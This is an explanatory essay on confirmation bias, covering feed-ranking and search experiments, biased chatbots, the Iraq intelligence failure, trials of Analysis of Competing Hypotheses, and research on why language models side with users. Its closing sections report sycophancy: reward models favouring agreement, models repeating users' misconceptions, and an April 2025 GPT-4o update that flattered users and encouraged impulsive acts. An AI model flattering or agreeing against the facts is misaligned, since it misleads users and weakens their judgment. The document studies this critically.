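Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects on attitudes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,256 Americans who installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024 that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

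On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than a separate control group. These shifts are small, though Piccardi and colleagues equate them with at least three years of change in American partisan hostility. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. Most participants (74.2%) noticed no effect on their experience of X.

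Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the platform's own ranking. For about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. A combined index of views on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Party allegiance and hostility between parties did not change measurably.

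Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. Users who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who left it kept following the same accounts. This might also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes when they turned the algorithms off on Facebook and Instagram. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, so the comparison between turning the algorithm on and turning it off is less reliable than either result alone.

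The algorithm persuaded users, but it mostly didn't create a filter bubble. It raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, so Democrats saw more from the other side than they would have in a chronological feed. Activists' posts were an exception, since the algorithm promoted those from the user's own side more strongly. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, so the 5.4% figure suggests that Democrats had already excluded most conservative content through their choice of accounts.

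### How a belief gets into a search

A search engine that treats everyone alike can still return one-sided results. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, explain that this starts with the user's choice of words. Someone who thinks caffeine is unhealthy types "caffeine health risks", the engine returns the pages that best match those words, and these support what the person already thought. They tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 people in total, and registered their plans in advance for 14 of the studies.

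People's beliefs slightly affected their search terms. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as nuclear energy and future crime rates, and wrote a search term for each. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis then rated the slant of every term. Belief and slant correlated on all six topics, at between 0.13 and 0.24. When another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Across these results, belief accounted for between less than 2% and about 12% of the variation in slant. On the six set topics, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way or the other, and the rest were neutral.

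In the four studies that asked, only 5% to 11% of people said they had searched to confirm a belief, and the effects remained when Leung and Urminsky excluded them. These answers can't rule out confirmation bias, since people may be unaware of it, but the wording of their searches could also come from an ordinary positive test strategy.

Leung and Urminsky tested how slanted search terms affect beliefs by assigning the terms at random. Across six studies, 1,658 people searched Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then gave their opinion. On every topic, the two groups' opinions differed in the direction of their assigned phrases. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, ranged from 0.29 for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. On caffeine,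 where 7 was the most positive rating, people who searched for benefits averaged 5.06, those who searched for risks averaged 3.51, and a third group that searched for both averaged 4.43.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether the search phrases themselves had influenced people's beliefs. They told 251 people that they were looking at results for the benefits of caffeine, its risks or both, but showed everyone the same page. Beliefs did not differ between the groups, so the difference in the original study must have come from the results. However, the assigned phrases were more slanted than most of the terms people write for themselves, so these studies show how far one-sided results can move a belief but don't measure the effect of a typical search.

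Another study came closer to ordinary use. People named a food or drink, wrote their own search term and entered it into what looked like a new search engine. Whatever they typed, the engine showed them Google's results for either the health benefits or the health risks of the item. Those who saw benefits rated the item 4.30 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw risks.

The article gives the effect size as *d* = 1.97, which would be enormous, but this does not fit its other figures. With 674 people in two groups of similar size, the reported *t* value of 4.51 implies:

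*d* ≈ 2 × 4.51 ÷ √674 ≈ 0.35

The printed number, 1.97, is probably the standard deviation, since dividing the difference of 0.68 points by it also gives about 0.35, a modest effect from a single page of results.

Written answers from a chatbot had similar effects. Leung and Urminsky showed each of 774 people ChatGPT 3.5's answer to one of the slanted phrases. The answers acknowledged the other side; the one about the benefits of caffeine also warned that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Even so, people's beliefs differed depending on which phrase had produced the answer they read, with effect sizes of 0.50 to 0.53 for gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy. (For caffeine the article prints *d* = 0.1 and *p* < 0.001, which cannot both be right with fewer than 200 people on the topic.) A caution in an AI summary may therefore leave much of its slant intact, though the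 study did not test the answers without the caution.

Search results can affect what people do as well as what they say. In a Dutch laboratory study, 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

Leung and Urminsky measured how much of a belief's persistence comes from the search itself. They asked 751 people what they thought about caffeine before and after a search. Some used their own search terms, and the rest used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of initial belief was associated with 0.64 points of later belief among people who used their own terms, and 0.55 points among those who used the balanced term. This difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.029), though the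 article prints it as 0.14 when the two slopes differ by 0.09. The slant of people's search terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64.

Most of the persistence in people's beliefs therefore had causes other than narrow searching. Some of it may be reasonable, because a person who already knows something about caffeine should not discard that knowledge after one page of results.

### A second search, a warning or broader results

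Leung and Urminsky also tested ways to reduce the effect. The simplest was to ask people to search again, in case they noticed how narrow their first search had been. This did not help, and final beliefs correlated more strongly with initial ones after two searches (0.73) than after one (0.58). Only 130 people took part, which may be too few to detect a small benefit.

A warning worked better before the search than after it. Leung and Urminsky asked 431 people to consider how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite search term. When they asked after people had searched and given their opinions, those who had searched for caffeine's benefits rated it 1.67 points higher than those who had searched for its risks. When they asked before the search, the gap was 0.87 points. Like Enke's reminder about the hidden numbers, the early question removed only about half of the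 error.

The remaining tests changed only the results. In each one, people wrote their own queries and did not know that the system might broaden the answer.

| What people searched for | Broader version | Average belief, narrow version | Average belief, broader version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and thinking ability (770 people) | Search results from both sides | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| Effects of caffeine (193 people) | Results for the user's term alternating with results for risks and benefits | 4.22 | 4.72 |
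| Age and mental ability (793 people) | Chatbot with instructions to cover several perspectives | 3.40 | 3.98 |

All three differences were statistically significant. People also rated the broader results about as useful and relevant as the narrow ones. Relevance is the usual reason for ranking results narrowly, so a company might otherwise expect its users to object to broader ones. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in having a "Search Broadly" button.

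The chatbot test is the most useful of the three for assistant designers. The researchers changed only the instructions, and both versions answered the user's question in about 250 words. By contrast, the search engine that showed both sides of the debate about age ignored the user's own term.

The studies don't show whether broader results made anyone more accurate, because they measured beliefs about questions that have no single agreed answer. A change of belief is not necessarily an improvement, since in another of the experiments a search engine that secretly showed people only the benefits of caffeine also changed their beliefs. Leung and Urminsky warn that broader results could expose some people to misinformation they would not otherwise have seen, such as false claims about where Barack Obama was born. They expect the method to work less well when people hold strong political views,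 and to be no help with simple facts such as the opening hours of the Eiffel Tower.

Some AI search tools already broaden queries. Leung and Urminsky found that an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it did not do this consistently. When they repeated the caffeine study using this version of Bing, the slant of the query still affected people's beliefs.

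### From search terms to conversation

People have more room to reveal what they think in a conversation than in a search box. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports an early experiment on this, in which 115 Americans each researched one of three disputed topics, such as student debt relief, and wrote a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same balanced collection of 18 documents in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

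Sharma and colleagues took the percentage of each person's queries that leaned towards their existing view and subtracted the percentage that leaned against it. The difference averaged 1.5 points with the search engine, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave sources. Links to sources had no effect. People made only three or four queries each, so 15 points is about half a query per person.

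The more one-sided questions did not change what people said they believed about the topic, and their essays favoured their original view equally in all three groups. Sharma and colleagues think the balanced collection may have protected them. But when people then read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users more strongly favoured the one that matched their existing view. Their agreement with the two articles differed by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points among search engine users.

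Selective exposure also persisted with the chatbot. Users of the conventional search engine clicked on an average of 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it. Chatbot users had no list to choose from, but they spent longer on answers that supported their view (117 seconds versus 79).

In a second experiment with 223 people, Sharma and colleagues used biased chatbots, some that agreed with the user and others that disagreed. Each biased chatbot searched only documents that were neutral or on its own side, and had instructions to favour that side in its answers. The neutral group were the chatbot users from the first experiment, so the researchers did not assign people to all three groups at the same time.

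| | Chatbot agreed with the user | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot disagreed with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for the user's view minus queries against it | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Essay sentences for the user's view minus sentences against it | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Movement towards the user's original view (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The clearest effect was on the questions people asked. An agreeing chatbot nearly tripled the questions' lean towards the user's own side, whereas a disagreeing one reduced it only slightly. The differences in essays and attitudes between the agreeing and neutral chatbots fell just short of statistical significance. Because Sharma and colleagues changed the documents and the instructions together, they can't say how much of the effect came from the selection of evidence and how much from slanted wording.

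Even so, the result suggests how a small bias in the user could grow. Leung and Urminsky found only a weak link between belief and the wording of a single query, but an assistant that agrees with the user may make the next query more one-sided than the last. The users in Sharma and colleagues' experiment probably would not have noticed, since they did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased in their favour than the neutral one.

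## Do intelligence analysts favour their own hypothesis, and do structured methods help?

Intelligence analysts weigh evidence for a living, unlike most participants in the experiments so far, who had no special training in it. Intelligence agencies have spent decades trying to stop their analysts from favouring the answer they expect. The most detailed accounts of analysts still doing this come from official inquiries into intelligence failures.

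### Iraq's supposed weapons

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies stated in a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active programmes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that the Estimate had overstated what the agencies' own reports showed. The committee blamed a collective presumption that Iraq had active and growing weapons programmes, and found no evidence that political pressure was the cause.

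The presumption had some basis, since Iraq had lied about its weapons before 1991 and the agencies had then underestimated its nuclear progress. But it affected which evidence they looked for. The people who collected information from human sources were told to find out how many weapons Iraq was making and where it hid them, but never whether it had any. When a source denied that the programmes existed, analysts and collectors assumed that the source was lying or didn't know. They treated sources who reported weapons activity as valuable.

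The presumption also affected how analysts read the evidence they had. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited a vaccine institute that the Estimate had described as a biological weapons site. They found no sign of weapons work, and analysts put this down to the inspectors' inexperience with Iraqi deception. Analysts also took the general lack of clear evidence as proof of how well Iraq was hiding its programmes, so by then a search that found nothing would hardly have counted against their hypothesis.

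Some of the evidence could not have settled the question. Iraq often used front companies to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, and analysts argued that it would only hide these purchases if it wanted the goods for weapons. But Iraq also used front companies to buy legitimate goods, because the official route was slow and secret deals made corruption easier. It would probably have bought in secret whether or not the goods were for weapons, so the secrecy had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

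One episode resembles an AI assistant selecting evidence for its user. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. The CIA had outside contractors analyse the tubes. The contractors saw only the information the CIA gave them, heard nothing from other agencies about their analyses, and finished in one day. The committee did not count this as a real challenge to the CIA's view. International inspectors later found that Iraq's explanation fitted all the evidence they saw in the country.

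The committee saw the same imbalance in its own inquiry. In late October 2003, its staff asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted their assessments. The agencies replied in early November that they were working on it, and that they had found another six volumes of material supporting the assessments. The contradictory material arrived in late November.

The agencies already had formal ways to challenge an assumption. In devil's advocacy, someone has the job of arguing against the prevailing view, and a red team is a separate group that looks for weaknesses in that view. The committee found that nobody used either method to question whether Iraq had active programmes, because nobody saw a need to.

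A similar presumption had left Israel unprepared in 1973. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had weapons that could neutralise Israel's air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. It therefore took the massing of Egyptian troops for an exercise. Both countries attacked on Yom Kippur, 6 October. Israeli military intelligence later set up a unit whose regular job was to argue against prevailing assessments, so that they would be challenged even if no one saw a need.

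### Many reports from few sources

The daily summaries that American leaders read about Iraq were more misleading than the Estimate. A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman examined some of them for its March 2005 report, including articles from the President's Daily Brief, a short collection of intelligence for the president and a few senior officials. The commission found that attention-grabbing headlines and constant repetition gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources. The White House (2005) later quoted this passage to defend itself, because the commission had also said that the underlying intelligence was not markedly different from what Congress received.

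Such a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it accurately repeats a report. In the example of the twenty documents, each supporting file doubled the odds because none merely repeated another. Five briefs based on the same informant justify only one doubling, to odds of 2 to 1, but a reader who mistakes them for five independent reports would reach 32 to 1. Most of the reporting on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up and whom American intelligence had never been able to question directly.

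The commission also noticed that readers' questions affected what the briefs covered. When a senior official asked about an article, the answer often went out as a further brief. One official's strong interest could therefore produce many briefs on a topic, and other officials might take the number as a sign that the topic was important.

Uncertainty also disappeared as analysts built one assessment on another. The Estimate judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and might have as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agents. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, this judgment rested largely on an earlier one that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002, which in turn rested largely on the presence of a particular tanker truck. The Estimate did not describe this chain of reasoning. If a conclusion depends on all of three such steps, and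 each has a 70% chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 34% chance of being right.

Inquiries like these are limited as evidence about analysts in general because they begin with a known failure, and nobody holds a comparable inquiry when analysts' expectations turn out to be right. The committee's staff tried to set aside what was learned after the war, and the committee acknowledged that a careful analyst can still be completely wrong. Experimenters can give all participants the same evidence and compare how they use it.

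### The bias in experiments

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) cite the Senate report as anecdotal evidence of confirmation bias, and note in a footnote that doing so may itself be an example of the bias. They found only one earlier experiment on a complex analytic task, by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989). In that study, pairs of army intelligence analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would use to attack, then received 45 reports in three rounds. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

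The analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, even though the new evidence was balanced. They sought confirming evidence and gave it more weight than contrary evidence. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their hypothesis, but often treated it as neutral and sometimes took it for enemy deception, as analysts later did with Iraq.

Cheikes and colleagues tried to reproduce this result at MITRE, an American research organisation. Twelve of their 24 participants had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years. Participants considered why a gun turret on the battleship USS *Iowa* had exploded in 1989. The three possible explanations were that a crew member had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, that friction had created a spark, or that a sailor had planted a device. Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. After each round, they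 divided 100 points among the explanations according to how likely they thought each was. They also scored every piece of evidence from −2 to +2 for each explanation.

The more points participants gave an explanation, the more strongly they thought the next round of evidence supported it (a correlation of 0.31). The correlation was weaker among participants with experience as analysts (0.23) than among the others (0.47). Of 984 scores for evidence that the researchers thought bore on an explanation, only 14 pointed in the opposite direction from the researchers' own. The bias was in how heavily participants weighted the evidence, for example by giving +2 instead of +1 to evidence that fitted their favourite explanation.

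These results are less certain than they look. The researchers calculated the overall correlation by combining nine correlations from the same 24 people and treating them as 216 separate observations, which makes chance findings look more significant. The evidence participants scored also included conflicting expert testimony, so someone who trusted one set of experts throughout would favour their explanation early and score later evidence for it highly, even if the early belief had no effect on the later scores. The experiment appeared again in 2008 as a journal article by Lehner and colleagues, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

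A later study, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), found no such bias in most participants. The researchers gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets short problems, each with two hypotheses and twelve pieces of evidence. They had already marked each piece as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and they arranged the evidence so that participants' choices would show which kind the participants had relied on.

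Only 12 of the 62 participants (19.4%) chose as if they had counted just the consistent evidence. Another 9 (14.5%) relied on the inconsistent evidence alone, and 41 (66.1%) balanced the two. Most also changed their answer when the researchers changed how credible the evidence was. But the participants did not start with a favourite hypothesis or decide for themselves what each item meant, so the study left out two important sources of bias.

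Dhami and colleagues argue that critics have overstated how biased analysts are. In a survey they cite, 113 analysts said they used careful methods at least as often as quick, intuitive ones at every stage of their work, though people may not describe their own habits accurately. In an experiment they also cite, by Maegherman and colleagues (2020), 191 law students read about a suspect who seemed guilty and then chose what else to ask. The students asked more questions that could point to innocence than ones that could confirm guilt. But all of them had just received training in a structured method or information about cognitive bias, which may have encouraged this.

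The common view that analysts are biased therefore rests on fairly little evidence. Two small experiments found that people gave too much weight to evidence for their preferred answer, and in the second, analysts did this less than the other participants. There is even less evidence on which documents analysts would choose to read from a large archive, because in most of these studies the researchers chose the evidence for them.

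### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the best-known method for reducing the bias, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which scores each item of evidence against several hypotheses in a table. After the September 11 attacks and the Iraq failure, a 2004 US law required the agencies to use structured methods of this kind. In *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article on the CIA's website, Niemoczynski (2025) describes Heuer's work as still widely influential.

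Heuer explained the method in a 1999 book, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. It has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of analysts who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and judge how well it fits each hypothesis.
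4. Reconsider the hypotheses and remove evidence that doesn't help to separate them.
5. Rank the hypotheses, mainly by how much evidence counts against each.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items that might be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the less likely ones.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

In the company case, an analyst might compare three hypotheses. The scores below are illustrative and run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

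| Evidence | The company is hiding losses | The accounts are wrong by mistake | The accounts are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager asked to postpone a write-down | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Nobody had revalued the stock in one warehouse for two years | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| A former employee complained that the accounts looked too good | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The auditor confirmed that the write-down was in the right quarter | −2 | −2 | +2 |
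| The board agreed to publish the loss | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Total of the minus scores | −4 | −3 | −2 |

The hypothesis with the fewest points against it ranks first, which here is that the accounts are sound. The complaint fits all three hypotheses equally, because a former employee might complain whatever the state of the accounts. It therefore has no diagnostic value, and deleting it does not change the ranking. An analyst who considered only the first hypothesis would probably have counted the complaint as support.

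The method counts minus scores for a related reason. A false hypothesis can have a long list of supporting evidence if most of that evidence would also fit the true one. The auditor's letter still counts against the suspicion, however long the list becomes. Heuer's approach resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it.

Critics reply that Popper was writing about universal claims. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but one letter does not refute the claim that a company is hiding losses, since the auditor could be mistaken. Ignoring the plus scores also discards information. Suppose an item would turn up 90% of the time if the first hypothesis were true and 60% of the time if the second were. An analyst might reasonably mark it as consistent with both, so it would add nothing to either total. But each such item multiplies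 the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and ten independent ones multiply them by about 58.

For someone who relies on an AI assistant, the second step is the weak point, because ACH can correct how an analyst weighs evidence but can't account for evidence the analyst never received. If the analyst in our case fills in the table using only the three documents from the assistant's summary, the totals are 0 for hidden losses, −1 for a mistake and −2 for sound accounts. This reverses the earlier ranking, even though the individual scores are unchanged.

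### Does the method work?

The most informative trial, reported by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day of ACH training and used the method, while the rest worked in their own way. All of them had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. By assuming that the characteristics were independent, the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities, which were 46% for the Conda tribe and 31% for the next most likely one.

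| What the analysts did | With ACH (25) | Without ACH (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve pieces of evidence | 23 | 17 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 | 8 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 | 1 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 | 13 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 | 8 |

ACH made analysts more thorough but no more likely to find the answer. One reason is that the method leaves out prior probabilities, such as each tribe's share of the population. ACH users were also less consistent. Nine of the 25 reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, whereas all 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could check were consistent.

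Few of the untrained analysts showed the bias that ACH is meant to correct. Of the 20 who set out the evidence in a table or list, four added up only the supporting items. Fourteen drew a table laid out like Heuer's without being told to.

The researchers also asked all 50 analysts for the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. These four probabilities should add up to 100%, but their total averaged 154% without ACH and 177% with it. The average error was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH users were much better at judging which characteristics were useful (a correlation with the true values of 0.68, compared with 0.17), but their probabilities were no more accurate.

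Correcting the analysts' numbers afterwards helped far more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's numbers as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. For example, answers of 30%, 40%, 50% and 40% would become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought it down to 9, a total reduction of 61%.

Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, so much of the gain from averaging the analysts' answers did not come from collective wisdom. But averaging their answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not. The calculation requires a question with a fixed list of possible answers, and it would not recover documents that everyone had missed.

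One objection to this trial is that real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) therefore used vaguer evidence, though its 227 participants were Canadian graduates from the general public, not analysts. They judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. In each of six cases, they read a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants with different reliability ratings.

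Before seeing any cases, participants gave their own probabilities for each of these terms. The researchers could then work out what each person should conclude. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75% and trusts one informant to be right 55% of the time and the other 95%. If the background check and the less reliable informant point to a street artist but the more reliable one says gang member, that person should put the chance of a gang member at about 84%.

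The ACH group did no better than the control group on any of several tests of coherence. Both groups gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, judged equivalent cases differently and changed their beliefs too little in response to the evidence. ACH users also treated some evidence as favouring one hypothesis when it supported both equally, which is the error the ACH table is supposed to expose.

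Karvetski and Mandel describe two other experiments on ACH. In the first, which used a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons, Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received the evidence. In the second, by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), people using ACH tended to count two pieces of evidence as independent even when one always accompanied the other. They did this even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. A method with this weakness would not have protected readers of the daily briefs, who saw the same few sources repeatedly.

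The *Iowa* experiment is the main evidence that ACH can reduce the bias. Among participants without experience as analysts, the correlation between belief and the scoring of later evidence was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among those with experience, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, not a significant difference. But each of the four groups had only five to seven people. ACH users also scored each item as they read it, while the others scored everything at the end, so ACH was not the only difference between them.

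The layout of the table may also matter. In their other study, Dhami and colleagues gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same kind of problem the Dutch analysts had, but in three formats. The share who relied only on consistent evidence was 61.8% with Heuer's layout, 67.3% with plain text and 39.2% with a table that listed the hypotheses down the side and the evidence across the top. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read all the evidence about one hypothesis in a single row. The study tested only the format, not the other steps of ACH, and each problem had only two hypotheses.

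### What defenders say

According to Karvetski and Mandel, Heuer defended structured methods by saying that they may not be perfect but are almost certain to do no harm and will probably do some good. An experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin counts against the claim that they do no harm, because participants' combined probability judgments were less accurate after they used ACH than before.

Defenders can also say that the analysts in the British trial didn't really use the method. Only 5 of the 25 ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as they had been trained to, while 19 counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence. The trial therefore shows what happens when an agency teaches ACH, not what would happen if everyone followed it exactly. Dhami, Belton and Mandel answer that the analysts had good reason to depart from the rule, because counting both kinds uses more of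 the evidence. Britain's own defence intelligence handbook also departs from the rule, by having analysts score how likely each piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and then add up all the scores.

Another defence of ACH is that the experiments were too simple to show its value. The US National Academies note that the method directs an analyst's attention to all the evidence and all the hypotheses, and that structured methods are also meant to improve teamwork and record the reasoning behind a judgment. Such a record may matter much more with hundreds of reports than with twelve clues on one page. But Dhami, Belton and Mandel argue that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, it is unlikely to help when the evidence is also ambiguous and unreliable. Their argument doesn't rule out that a written record helps memory when there is a lot of evidence, although the *Iowa* experiment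 used 60 pieces of evidence and still found no benefit for experienced analysts.

The trials also provide little evidence about the first step, listing the hypotheses, because the researchers usually supplied them. All 25 of the untrained British analysts listed all four tribes because they were in the instructions. In the case of Iraq, the agencies did not seriously consider that there might be no active programmes. Requiring them to write that hypothesis at the top of a column might have helped, even if the scoring that followed was poor.

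Working in groups does not seem to remove the bias. In a 2008 study by Convertino and colleagues, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH, and all of them showed the bias. It was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. The study had no comparison group without ACH, so it can't show whether the method helped.

Other kinds of training have some experimental support. Dhami, Belton and Mandel describe a 1984 study in which people were less inclined to dismiss contrary evidence after imagining how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. They also cite a video game that showed players their own confirmation bias and let them practise avoiding it. A single session reduced the bias for at least two months.

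### Structured methods for language models

Using ACH to compare 400 files with three hypotheses means filling in 1,200 cells, so a human analyst has to choose a few files first. A language model could fill in every cell, but its scores could still be biased, as models' scores were when Asaad and colleagues asked them to read the same company reports from the viewpoints of different investors.

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether structured methods improve the hypotheses that language models propose. They took 988 documents or sets of documents, including accident reports and company filings, and removed the conclusions. Fifteen models then suggested explanations or ideas worth investigating. In one condition they answered directly, and in another they could choose from twelve structured techniques adapted from intelligence analysis, including ACH. Another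 language model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into ratings. Human experts ranked the models in almost the same order.

The techniques helped some models and harmed others. Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest rating without them, gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second highest, lost nearly 60. These changes are substantial, given that the gap between the best and worst models was about 365 points without the techniques. Across all the models, the original rating barely predicted whether a model would gain. In some cases the techniques narrowed a model's set of hypotheses, although Heuer intended them to widen it.

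Because the models could choose among twelve techniques, the ratings don't show what ACH does on its own. The models also received the facts of each case in advance, and no user favoured an answer, so the experiment tests whether structured techniques help a model think of alternatives, but not whether they would make it search for evidence more fairly.

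## Why do language models side with their users?

Language models often shift their answers towards the one a user favours. Most researchers look for the cause in training, particularly in the ratings companies use to teach a model which answers people like.

### How ratings can reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text, and then usually learns from examples of good answers. Many companies add a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better. A second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict their choices and scores new answers. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes the kinds that score highly more likely. If people tend to pick answers that agree with the user, the reward model will score agreement highly and the language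 model will learn to agree.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined each link in this chain at the AI company Anthropic. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, and had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature mattered:

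probability that people prefer A to B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if B shows more, and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight of that feature. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability, and a total of 0 gives 50%.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response people chose, but no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Training can amplify even a preference this small. If people choose the agreeing answer 56 times out of 100 when two answers are otherwise equal, a reward model trained on their choices will score that answer slightly higher, and an assistant that always gave the highest-scoring answer would agree every time.

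The ratings also favoured truthful answers, so the preferences for truth and agreement compete when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions and the reward model behind Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters were also less reliable on harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so they were probably misled by convincing false arguments rather than swayed by flattery.

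The evidence that optimising for reward makes models more sycophantic is mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, repeated mistakes became less common. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so ratings cannot be its only source.

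### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model's responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that these ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

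OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the sycophantic version. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' response. User preference, which may have distorted the training, therefore also made the new version look like an improvement.

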